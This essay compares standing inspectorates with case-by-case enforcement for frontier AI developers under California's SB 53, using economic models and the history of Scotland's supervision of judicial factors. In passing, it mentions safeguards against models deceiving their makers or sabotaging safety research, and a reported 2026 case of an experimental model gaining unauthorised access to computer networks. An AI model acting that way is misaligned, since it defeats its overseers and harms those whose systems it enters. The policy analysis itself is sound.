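# Standing inspectorates or case-by-case enforcement for AI developers

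## The two approaches and how to compare them

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now require the companies that build the most capable AI models ("developers") to document how they manage serious risks. Each developer must publish or file compliance reports: a safety framework setting out its procedures, risk reports on its models, and reports of dangerous incidents. Because developers write these reports about themselves, somebody has to check whether the reports are true and whether developers do what they have promised.

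Governments have long had two ways of enforcing rules in other fields. One is an inspectorate, a permanent public body that routinely examines the firms or people under its charge, whether or not anyone has complained. Bank examiners and meat inspectors work for inspectorates. The other is case-by-case enforcement, in which a prosecutor, an agency or a private plaintiff acts against a particular suspected wrong, usually after harm or a complaint.

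### A skipped test

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework promising to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The release date is close, the managers think the new model is much like the last one, and nobody runs the test. The model goes on sale, and so far no one has been harmed.

Under California's 2025 law, SB 53, this is a violation. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to follow its own framework, to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and to make no materially false statement about its compliance. But no official has the job of routinely checking for skipped tests. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews the reports, but a skipped test does not count as one. The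 term covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer.

Discovery then depends on insiders and on attentive readers. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents may report violations to the state attorney general without retaliation, and the engineer who should have run the test may well be one of them. Outsiders have to rely on the published documents. A careful reader can notice that the developer's summary leaves the test out, but cannot tell if the developer falsely writes that it took place. By the time someone reports the missing test, the public has been using the model for days or months. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier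 Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue over noncompliance.

A real dispute came close to this in February 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its makers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found none. The Midas Project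 made its allegation public within about a week of the release, but it had no right to examine the internal judgments on which OpenAI's answer rested. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In the same story, an inspectorate's examiner with a standing right to see test logs and question staff can compare the framework with the logs and find that one entry is missing. If developers must submit results before release, the examiner may catch the gap before any customer does, but if the inspectorate visits twice a year, the model may already have been out for months. The examiner can then ask for the test, order a delay if the law gives that power, or make a referral, which is a report of suspected misconduct to a court or prosecutor that can punish it.

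None of this works if the examiner reads only what the developer chooses to send. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, founded during the Civil War to oversee national banks, was the first large federal business regulator in the United States. According to *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019), a history and survey of nineteen large federal regulators, the office began by reviewing quarterly and monthly statements. Bankers soon made their banks look healthier in these statements than they were. Congress responded by requiring at least two surprise examinations of every national bank each year, at which examiners could enter any room and open any drawer. An AI inspectorate that only reviewed documents would probably miss a skipped test whenever the developer was willing to lie about it.

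### Supervision, audits and alarms

In the second version of the story, the power that matters is supervision, which combines routine access to a firm's non-public information with discretion over how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, takes the idea from banking, where supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and look at new products before launch. They may respond with a quiet word, a demand for changes or a formal penalty. Van Loo's definition of a "regulatory monitor" requires only the access, meaning the regular collection of non-public information outside any legal investigation. An office that had to refer every breach it found, however small, would have that access but hardly any discretion.

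An audit is a narrower check, by someone outside the firm, of whether the firm's statements are true and its practices meet a standard. The auditor may be a private company, may come only once, and usually has no power to order anything. Audits differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI developers, from a review of a few weeks with limited inside information up to continuous verification designed to catch active deception. A short audit of a model's behavior could easily miss that a test was never run, unless the auditor also asked for the records of the release decision.

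Political scientists often describe the wider contrast as one between "police patrols" and "fire alarms", a distinction McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) drew in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise a patrol as centralised, active, direct and costly, with the overseer reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With a fire alarm, the overseer sets up a system through which citizens and interest groups watch for problems and call for help. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about congressional oversight of government agencies, and they thought alarms were often more efficient. Their argument depends on someone being well placed to notice a problem. In the Codex dispute, an outside group could do so because the relevant documents were public. If a company falsified a test report, there might be nobody outside the company who could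 detect it.

### Four functions

Both approaches involve four separate jobs: writing the rules, examining conduct, deciding guilt and punishing. One body may do all four, or a regime may divide them among several. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential proposal from Anderljung and colleagues (2023), treated setting standards as a separate building block from the reporting and enforcement that have to follow.

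California's division is unusual in its first step, because the legislature wrote the general duty but each developer writes the detailed rules it must obey, in its framework. There is a case for this. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that governments should start with high-level principles, because safety practices are young and regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them in detail. But they add that regulators and third parties must closely oversee how developers comply. California adopted the flexible rules without the close oversight. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what a sentence in the framework meant, no examiner had settled its meaning beforehand.

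Examining firms and punishing them are hard to combine. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the mortgage crisis of 2008, at first sent enforcement lawyers along on its routine visits to banks. According to Van Loo, bankers objected relentlessly and the bureau gave up the practice. A former official explained that the two jobs had turned out to be very different. People speak less freely to an examiner who has brought a prosecutor, but firms may stop listening to an examiner who has no prosecutor to call on. The bank examiners of the 1860s were nearly in that position. They could not litigate, and they seldom used their main sanction, revoking a bank's charter, because their purpose was to keep banks from closing.

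In practice, many American inspectors have more than one function. Some investigate, negotiate multimillion-dollar settlements and file formal charges. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reviewed Van Loo's article and pointed out the oddity that US administrative law separates functions within agencies for formal proceedings, yet monitors can in effect exercise all of an agency's powers and largely escape those constraints.

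For these reasons, a government rarely faces a strict choice between the two approaches. An inspectorate may need a court to punish the violations it finds, and a prosecutor may build a case on reports that another office has read. The agencies in Van Loo's survey combine the approaches in many ways. The Federal Trade Commission has had the power to demand reports from companies since 1914, but it has never had explicit authority to enter their premises and inspect them for its consumer-protection work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines firms mostly after someone has accused them of discrimination, but it also collects confidential workforce data every year from firms that nobody has accused.

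California is moving towards a mix of the two approaches. Its attorney general, whose usual role is enforcement, is building in-house expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which cites a Reuters interview. A predecessor to SB 53 included compulsory outside audits, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 omits them. The sponsor of both bills predicted that the audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers.

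### What guardians and trustees have in common with AI developers

AI supervision is too new to have much of a record. Some of the longest records of supervision concern fiduciaries, who are legally bound to manage property or affairs for someone else's benefit, such as trustees or the guardians of adults with dementia. Several countries have had a public office check fiduciaries, as Scotland has with its Accountant of Court, while elsewhere the courts have waited for a relative to complain. Governments now face a similar choice over AI.

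The two situations are alike in two ways. First, guardians and developers both hold power over people who cannot easily watch how they use it: the woman with dementia does not read her bank statements, and the public does not read a developer's test logs. Second, both write the reports on their own conduct and can make themselves look good in them. A guardian who leaves a withdrawal out of the annual account and a developer who leaves a failed test out of its risk report are both counting on nobody comparing the report with what happened.

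The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on measurement. An auditor can check that the opening balance plus receipts minus payments equals the closing balance, then compare the result with records from a bank that has no stake in the matter. There is no equivalent calculation for AI risk. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on stand-in tests while it worked on better ones. The logs of those tests also come from the developer's own computers. The comparison therefore works well for narrow questions, such as whether the report arrived, whether the test ran, and whether it ran before the release, but poorly for judging whether the test was any good.

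Other differences affect how far the lessons apply. Developers generally have no legal fiduciary duty to the public, so they may pursue profit where a trustee may not. A dishonest guardian can often be made to repay, whereas SB 53 addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An office that audits guardians deals with many people of modest means, while an AI inspectorate would oversee a few rich companies that could hire away its staff. This raises the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. However, with so few firms, the inspectorate could get to know each of them well.

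### Five yardsticks

Comparing the approaches across such different fields requires common measures. Five cover most of what matters: the share of misconduct detected, speed, deterrence, the ability to correct a fault before it causes harm, and cost.

The share of misconduct detected is the number of violations found divided by the number committed, but the number committed is unknown. If an office doubles its staff and then finds twice as many violations, conduct may have worsened or the office may be catching a larger share of violations. Counts of lawsuits are even less informative because they include only the wrongs that someone noticed and thought worth pursuing. The better studies avoid this problem by examining a random sample of firms thoroughly or by assigning inspections at random.

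Speed has two parts, the time from the wrong to its discovery and the time from discovery to action. Fire alarms can discover a wrong quickly when the evidence is public, as the Midas Project did. When the evidence is not public, the wrong may be discovered only once it has caused damage. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after an experimental model allegedly gained unauthorised access to several computer networks in July 2026, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

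Penalising a firm can deter both that firm and others; the effect on others is called general deterrence. The size of the penalty matters as well as the chance of detection. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and bad publicity may hurt more than the fine. Inspectorates can also sanction a firm without going to court, by returning more often and asking for more.

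American drug regulation shows why we should measure an approach's ability to correct problems before they cause harm separately from its speed. In the late 1930s at least 73 people died after taking a new elixir for sore throats. The manufacturer had not tested it, and animal tests would have shown that it was poisonous. Even a prompt lawsuit would have come too late for those who died. Congress then required companies to send safety information to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an examiner in her first months there, received a routine application for a sleeping pill, thalidomide, and kept asking for better evidence. She was still asking when reports of birth defects arrived from Germany, where the drug harmed an estimated 10,000 babies. This case is the best argument for inspectorates, but it also shows how much they can depend on the examiner.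 Kelsey's supervisor had told her the application was an easy one, and approval was automatic if an examiner didn't respond in time, so a more compliant examiner would have let the drug through under the same law.

The last yardstick, cost, includes more than salaries. Wills lists several burdens that supervision can impose: uncertainty for firms about what will satisfy the supervisor, delay to useful products, and a new target for hackers, since the supervisor holds the firms' secrets. Wrongful findings are also a cost. If OpenAI's reading of its framework was right, a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex would have punished a company that had kept its commitments. Courts guard against such errors with procedure, which is slow and expensive. Inspectors' decisions are cheaper, but Van Loo found them largely invisible to the public and often beyond judicial review, so the public may never learn that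 inspectors wrongly faulted a firm or wrongly cleared it. In the full-length article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accordingly reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim and the aim outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion. Wills believes that AI developers are such a case. A sceptic can accept these conditions but doubt that they are met for AI developers, and much of that dispute depends on how many skipped tests would come to light without an inspector.

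## What economic theory predicts

Economists have compared inspection with lawsuits for decades, mostly for problems like pollution and restaurant fires. Their models are simple, but they identify the few facts that determine whether a developer would be better off running a safety test or skipping it.

### When a breach pays

Most of this work builds on Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People break the law when they expect to gain more by it than they could by using their time and resources in other ways. For a firm that cares only about its average gains and losses, this reduces to the deterrence condition. The firm complies when

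*chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach*

If skipping a test saves $10 million and the chance of a penalty is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 million.

For a risk-neutral firm, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction, while people who dislike it respond more to a harsher punishment. Experienced judges commonly believed that certainty mattered more than severity, and Becker pointed out that if they were right, offenders must on balance like risk.

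Raising the chance of a penalty also costs the government more than raising its size. Detecting more offences takes more investigators, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing, because the money only changes hands. Governments can therefore save money by hiring few inspectors and setting very large fines, but only where firms can pay those fines and the law allows them. Raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay adds no deterrence, and the law may cap fines well below that level. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would by itself do little to deter a developer that saves $10 million by a single breach, even if discovery were certain.

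In Becker's model, the best policy minimises the combined cost of offences, of catching offenders and of punishing them. Some offences still occur under this policy, because stopping them would cost more than the harm they do.

### A worked example

Lawsuits complicate the formula, because victims sue only after something has gone wrong and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, included both limits. A firm's expected liability in this model is

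*chance of harm × chance of a suit × the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller*

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court might award. Such a firm takes too little care, because harm beyond the value of its assets costs it nothing more.

Skipping a safeguard saves a hypothetical developer $20 million a year but creates a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $5 billion of harm. The harm averages $100 million a year, five times what the safeguard costs. But victims would win their suits only 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because they could not prove which company's model was involved, and the developer could pay at most $2 billion. The table shows what skipping the safeguard would cost the developer in an average year under different arrangements. The developer installs the safeguard only if that figure exceeds $20 million.

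| Arrangement | Average yearly cost of skipping | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | 2% × 30% × $2 billion = $12 million | Skips |
| Inspectorate that detects half of breaches, $60 million penalty | 50% × $60 million = $30 million | Installs |
| Same inspectorate, $1 million penalty | 50% × $1 million = $0.5 million | Skips |
| Lawsuits alone, but 60% succeed | 2% × 60% × $2 billion = $24 million | Installs |
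| Lawsuits as in the first row, plus the inspectorate with a $20 million penalty | $12 million + $10 million = $22 million | Installs |

An inspectorate limited to a $1 million penalty could still reduce harm if it had the power to order faults corrected. Suppose it examines the model before release, finds the missing safeguard half the time and has it installed, which cuts the average yearly harm from $100 million to $50 million. The developer might still skip the safeguard and hope to escape notice, because being caught would cost it only a small fine on top of the $20 million it should have spent anyway. Skipping the safeguard becomes more expensive on average than installing it if the order also keeps the model off the market and the delay costs more than $19 million in lost sales. The power to delay a release may therefore be the most important power for a regulator with weak fines.

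Litigation becomes the better option if 60 per cent of suits succeed instead of 30 per cent, with all else unchanged, because the threat of damages is then enough to make the developer install the safeguard. An accident that the safeguard prevents never leads to a lawsuit, so enforcement costs society almost nothing, while an inspectorate would have to keep visiting a firm that was already behaving well. Litigation would also suffice if the success rate stayed at 30 per cent but the developer could pay the full $5 billion, since its expected liability would then be $30 million.

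### Four factors, applied to AI

In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability here means damages after an accident, which is narrower than case-by-case enforcement. California's attorney general, for instance, can sue over a broken promise that has hurt nobody. But Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, notes that the important difference is whether harm triggers the check, and that a fine imposed after an accident works much like damages. The comparison therefore also applies to any enforcer who waits for harm. If an enforcer acts on complaints before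 any harm occurs, the chance of a suit depends on whether somebody notices and reports the breach.

When firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, liability seems at first to be a better choice than regulation. Shavell gives the example of a backyard tree that might damage a neighbour's garage, a risk an authority would probably know little about. In the formal model, the regulator cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones, so it sets a single standard suited to the average. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions, and dangerous ones spend too little. AI developers certainly know their own models better than officials do. But an inspectorate in California could hold each developer to the framework that developer had written, so it would not need a single standard for all of them.

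A developer's knowledge helps only if the developer understands the danger. Shavell extended the model to cover a risk that the regulator understands and firms do not, and found that the case for regulation is stronger when firms underestimate the risk. A government might understand a risk better than developers do if it held secret intelligence about weapons programmes, or if it had read every developer's incident reports. Developers' knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them design their own safeguards, but a weak reason not to check that those safeguards exist.

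Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to favour an inspectorate for the worst harms. A large developer can compensate a user who loses money through bad advice, so liability gives it a reason to be careful. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so liability gives developers too little reason to prevent one. This judgment-proof problem can weaken fines too, though less, because a fine imposed before any harm occurs has to outweigh only the cost of the precaution. In the example, a $60 million penalty, which the developer can easily afford, is enough to prevent an accident that would do $5 billion of harm.

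Shavell notes that victims may not sue when a harm is hard to trace to a source, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single victim would find a suit worthwhile. For example, lung cancer may come from a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Victims of malicious software written with an AI model will probably not know which model the criminal used, and a large fraud may cost each victim too little to justify hiring a lawyer. These cases point towards an inspectorate. A user whom a chatbot has harmed directly is in a much better position, since the conversation may survive as evidence and there is an obvious company to sue.

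The best argument for litigation is its lower administrative cost. In the 2012 paper, Shavell imagines restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000 each. Sprinklers cut the chance of a fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and a fire does $100,000 of damage. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, which an inspectorate would spend on every restaurant. Under the negligence rule, by which a firm pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, a court checks only after a fire. A restaurant without sprinklers would expect to pay 4 per cent of $100,000, or $4,000, so it installs them. Only 1 per cent of restaurants then have fires, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

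Random inspections narrow the gap, but litigation is still cheaper. If the fine is also $100,000, inspectors must visit at least 2 per cent of restaurants to make sprinklers worthwhile, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant across the whole trade. Litigation costs less because leaving out the sprinklers raises a restaurant's chance of facing a court from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, while its chance of a random inspection stays at 2 per cent.

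This advantage probably matters less for AI. A sprinkler check costs a sixth of the $3,000 in expected damage that the sprinklers prevent. If examining the hypothetical developer cost $3 million a year, that would be only 3 per cent of the expected harm from skipping the safeguard. Shavell also assumes that checking costs the same before and after an accident, but acknowledges that an accident can destroy the evidence. A developer's test logs, for example, might be gone by the time anyone sued.

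### Monitoring, investigation and confession

An enforcer with limited staff has to divide its effort between checking everyone and following up reports. Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, call these monitoring and investigation. A monitor must decide how hard to look before knowing what offence, if any, has occurred, so trivial and serious offences get the same attention. An investigator starts from a report and can put more effort into serious cases.

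Mookherjee and Png conclude that the regulator must monitor if some offences go largely unreported or if investigation costs too much. It should then rely on monitoring alone for small offences and set fines that rise with their seriousness. For large offences, it should impose the maximum fine and vary how often it investigates. An AI inspectorate following this advice would use routine examinations to catch late reports and gaps in the records, and reserve its investigators for dangerous incidents.

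A grave breach by an AI developer, such as skipping a biological-weapons test, may produce no incident to report until an attack. An enforcer cannot adjust an investigation to the severity of an offence it does not know about, so monitoring for AI would have to cover some of the largest offences as well as the small ones.

Enforcers can also induce firms to report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model and found that the enforcer does not have to spend resources detecting firms that confess, and that those firms face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

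The inspectorate in the earlier example detects half of all breaches and fines developers $60 million for each one it detects. A developer that skips the safeguard and does not confess therefore faces an expected fine of $30 million. If the inspectorate offers a $29 million penalty to any developer that confesses before an examination, confessing is cheaper. The developer still gains nothing by skipping the safeguard, because the penalty exceeds the $20 million saved. For AI, an early confession also allows the developer to fix the fault and alerts other developers who may have the same one. This benefit may be worth more than the savings in staff.

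Offering leniency to developers that report their own violations works only if staying silent is risky. If the maximum penalty were $1 million and the chance of discovery 5 per cent, a developer that stayed silent would face an expected penalty of $50,000. Even a complete amnesty might not persuade it to confess, since a public admission could easily cost more than that in lost customers. A legal duty to report incidents has the same weakness when nobody checks for unreported ones.

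### Laws that cannot list every wrong

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows what counts as a breach. Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, argue that this is never fully true. They call a law complete if it unambiguously specifies every harmful action. They think no general law can do this, because it has to cover many people and unforeseen cases over a long period. Some laws have gaps, while others use terms with unclear boundaries. Fast technological change makes both problems worse.

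When the law is incomplete, somebody has to decide what it means in new cases. Courts can do this, but only after another party brings a case, because a judge who went looking for defendants would no longer be impartial. Regulators can start inquiries on their own initiative. In *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (2002), Pistor and Xu argue that enforcement by courts may suffer from "deterrence failure" when the law is incomplete. They use the term for the loss to society when a legal regime cannot deter harmful actions.

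Ambiguous wording, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, lowers the penalty a developer expects for acting on the reading that suits it. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that a court will accept that reading, the expected penalty is half what it would be under a clear rule.

Where law is highly incomplete, Pistor and Xu favour regulators only if officials can describe the dangerous type of action in standard terms and the action could do substantial harm to outsiders. Otherwise they prefer courts. AI development could do such harm, but only some of its dangerous actions can be described in standard terms. "Releasing a model before completing the promised tests" is easy to standardise, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a chatbot might mislead a vulnerable person. By this reasoning, an inspectorate should concentrate on the steps a developer takes before release and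 leave unfamiliar injuries to the courts.

Pistor and Xu draw their evidence from financial markets. They argue that regulators with the power to make rules and enforce them on their own initiative emerged in England, the United States and Germany because courts had failed to enforce highly incomplete law effectively. The history of one industry in three countries is suggestive but doesn't test the theory, and governments also create agencies for political reasons. In the 2002 paper, Pistor and Xu also accept that such enforcement is expensive and can stop activities that should be allowed.

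### Using both tools

Economists once tended to treat regulation and liability as substitutes. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that they work better together when there is uncertainty, for example about how much care a court will demand. Negligence suits alone are then inefficient, and a safety standard can correct this. The standard should be lower than it would be without lawsuits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, described its central result as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

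Shavell had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In his example, firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With no lawsuits, the best uniform standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, the standard can fall to $70, because the threat of liability makes all but the least dangerous firms spend more than that. If they have $70,000 in assets and a 65 per cent chance of being sued, the standard rises to $76. With $60,000 in assets and a 50 per cent chance, liability no longer makes any firm do more than the standard requires, so the standard returns to $86.12.

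AI developers face roughly all of these conditions at once, depending on the harm. For injuries to identifiable users, an inspectorate could set modest requirements and rely on the threat of damages for further deterrence. For catastrophes, the requirements would have to be strict enough to work without that threat. The two tools can also strengthen each other, an effect these models omit. If an inspectorate's records raised the success rate of suits in the worked example from 30 to 55 per cent, expected liability would rise from $12 million to $22 million, and the developer would install the safeguard without any fine.

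Economists disagree about whether a firm that has satisfied its regulator should still be open to lawsuits. Shavell thinks it should, because checking for every useful precaution would cost too much and regulators sensibly leave most of them to the courts. If a fire code doesn't mention oily rags in a storage closet, for example, that doesn't mean regulators considered the rags and judged them safe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from entering a market or inventing things even when society would gain. They conclude that compliance with a safety standard should protect a firm from liability altogether in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others.

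Which side is right about AI depends on how often courts would err and how much useful work the fear of lawsuits would prevent, and neither is known. Complete protection from lawsuits would be hard to justify if the inspectorate had examined only part of the developer's conduct, such as its biological-weapons tests but not how its chatbot treats a suicidal teenager.

### Inspectors who err or look away

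Inspectorates do best in the models that assume officials are competent and honest. Shavell assumes that regulators and courts never make mistakes, and Pistor and Xu set aside corruption and capture as secondary problems. Relaxing these assumptions changes the result of the worked example quite easily.

Suppose the inspectorate with the $60 million penalty still catches half of all breaches but also wrongly penalises 20 per cent of developers that have installed the safeguard. The expected penalty is still $30 million for skipping the safeguard, but it is now $12 million for installing it. The $18 million difference is less than the $20 million saving, so the developer skips. Wrongful findings therefore weaken the incentive to comply. The developer also skips if examiners sympathise with the industry and overlook half of the breaches they find, because the effective detection rate falls to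 25 per cent and the expected penalty to $15 million.

It may be difficult to tell whether an inspectorate is doing its job. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, study monitoring where outsiders can see neither the inspector's effort nor the true amount of misbehaviour. Few detected offences might mean that a diligent inspector has deterred firms from misbehaving, or that a lazy one has missed most offences. If the figures look the same in both cases, the inspector can get away with being lazy. Raising the penalty can then weaken deterrence, because it lowers the greatest effort that the inspector's employer can induce. The result reverses when inspectors care strongly about stopping wrongdoing, as Frances Kelsey evidently did.

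In *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995), Mookherjee and Png model a factory and an inspector who might take bribes from it. They find that a harsher penalty for corruption can lead to more pollution. An examiner of AI developers is perhaps more likely to be tempted by a job offer than by a bribe.

Firms can also change how easy they are to inspect. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, found that more thorough inspections encourage polluters to adopt technologies that are easier to monitor, while more frequent inspections may have the opposite effect and even increase pollution. Heyes therefore recommends thoroughness over frequency. AI developers could easily respond in the same way, since they decide how long to keep test logs and whether to put release decisions in writing. An AI inspectorate would probably do better with a few thorough examinations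 than with many quick ones, provided that some came before each major release.

Each of these calculations also needs a detection rate, which cannot be derived from theory. With a $60 million penalty, the hypothetical inspectorate has to detect more than a third of breaches before complying is more profitable than breaching. Only the records of real offices can show how hard that is to achieve.

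## Public offices that audit guardians, estate managers and charity trustees

Since 1849, Scotland has had an inspectorate for people who manage other people's property. It supervises judicial factors, whom the courts appoint to manage an estate (someone's land, money and belongings) when the owner cannot. The first factors it supervised managed estates for orphaned children, people who had gone away without leaving anyone in charge, and adults with mental illnesses or disabilities.

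### From court rules to a permanent officer

Judges had been writing rules for factors since at least 1690, according to the *Report on Judicial Factors* (2013) by the Scottish Law Commission, the public body that recommends reforms of Scots law. That year the Court of Session, Scotland's main civil court, made factors pay interest on rents they had collected or should have collected. In 1711 it required them to lodge an inventory, and in 1717 it banned them from taking gifts from creditors. By the time it issued fuller rules in 1730, many people were applying for factors.

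More than a century later, the UK Parliament's *Judicial Factors Act 1849* stated in its preamble that the regulations and the means of enforcing them were inadequate. Many factors had behaved with "great Irregularity", and "great Loss" had followed for the estates. The Act created a permanent officer, the Accountant of the Court of Session, to supervise factors.

The preamble was written to justify the law, and it gives no figures for the losses or for the number of dishonest factors. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the Scottish MP Sir William Rae had opposed a bill in 1836 for two accountants-general in the same court, arguing that nobody needed the new offices. Legislators who expected that objection again had a reason to make the losses sound large.

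The clauses about old cases are harder to dismiss, because Parliament is unlikely to have provided in such detail for cases that did not exist. Section 22 required existing factors who had never lodged an inventory to do so at once. Section 23 allowed the Accountant to note in the file that a case was so far gone that pursuing it was unlikely to benefit anyone. Parliament admitted in section 24 to a "great Arrear" in auditing factors' accounts and allowed the Treasury to hire temporary clerks to clear it.

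The backlog also shows that somebody was already supposed to audit the accounts before 1849 and had fallen far behind, so the system was not purely case-by-case enforcement. The failure Parliament described is therefore stronger evidence against rules without enough people to check them than against a well-run system of complaints and lawsuits.

### How the supervision worked

Suppose that in 1850 the court appointed a solicitor as factor for a ten-year-old orphan who owned a farm and £2,000 in savings. The solicitor could not start work until he had found "caution", another person's guarantee to cover any loss he caused. Within six months of the guarantee he had to give the Accountant a list of the farm's rents, leases and debts, the savings, and the furniture and livestock (section 3). The Accountant checked the list against the documents and both men signed it. From then on the factor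 had to account for everything on it. All the later checks depended on this list, so if the factor left the family silver off it, he could sell the silver without leaving a gap in his accounts.

Section 5 required the factor to put the cash in a separate bank account. If he held more than £50 for over ten days, he owed the estate 20 per cent a year on the excess. A factor who kept £550 in his desk for a year beyond the ten days would owe £100. He would also lose his post and his pay unless he had an innocent explanation.

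Once a year the factor closed his accounts and lodged them within a month, with a numbered receipt or other voucher for each entry (section 4). The Accountant could extend the deadline to at most three months after the closing date. Besides checking the arithmetic, the Accountant considered under section 13 whether the investments were sound and whether the factor had managed the estate well for the owner's benefit, and he could demand any information he needed. He also set the factor's pay for the year, so a careless factor could lose money without anyone taking him to court.

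The Accountant could check the factor's papers against the bank's records. Section 33 required the bank to show him every entry for the estate and let him take copies. If the factor claimed to have deposited £300 of rent and the bank's ledger showed £200, the Accountant could find the difference however well the factor had forged his accounts. An AI inspectorate would have no equivalent outside source. When a developer rents computers from a cloud company, that company's usage records might show whether a large test ran on a given date, but not what the test found.

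The audit report bound the factor unless he objected in writing within 20 days (section 15). If the Accountant rejected the objection, it went to a judge, and the factor needed the court's permission to charge the cost of the argument to the estate. Only the factor could appeal against the judge's ruling. This procedure forced disagreements about how to read a rule into the open early. OpenAI and the Midas Project, by contrast, could leave their dispute over the wording of a safety framework unresolved, since neither had to take it to anyone.

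The Accountant could give a factor orders, and if the factor ignored them, the Accountant reported him to a judge after giving him 48 hours to object (section 19). Under section 20, the Accountant had to report misconduct and neglect to the court, which could act on the report immediately. The court could fine the factor, withhold his pay, suspend him or remove him, and he still had to repay what the estate had lost. If the Accountant had reasonable grounds to suspect serious wrongdoing, he could refer the case to the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor (section 21). The Accountant could not punish anyone himself beyond setting the factor's pay.

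The Accountant could excuse a factor from the strict rules on his own authority if less than £20 was at stake, and with a judge's approval if the sum was larger (section 14). A factor who wanted to do something unusual, such as draining the fields or granting a lease for several years, first had to report the plan to the Accountant, who gave a written opinion for the court to consider (section 7). This review could help to stop a bad decision before it cost the orphan anything.

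Some of the rules that factors had to follow were deliberately crude. The Scottish Law Commission recounts an 1856 case in which a factor who was a solicitor gave the estate's legal work to his own firm. Although the firm had apparently charged less than another would have, the court refused to let him claim more than his out-of-pocket costs, because a factor must not have an interest that conflicts with his duty. An auditor can enforce such a rule by reading the name on an invoice, whereas a rule that allowed fair dealings with one's own firm would require the auditor to work out a fair price each time.

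### Checks on the Accountant

Parliament restricted the Accountant's own conduct and gave other people several ways to find out whether he was doing his job.

Section 9 barred the Accountant from any other post in the court and from private practice, directly or through a partner. He could not handle the money of any estate under the court's charge. He had two clerks and a salary of at most £600 a year. His separation from other paid work was not quite complete, because the court could pay him extra for reports on matters outside his official duties.

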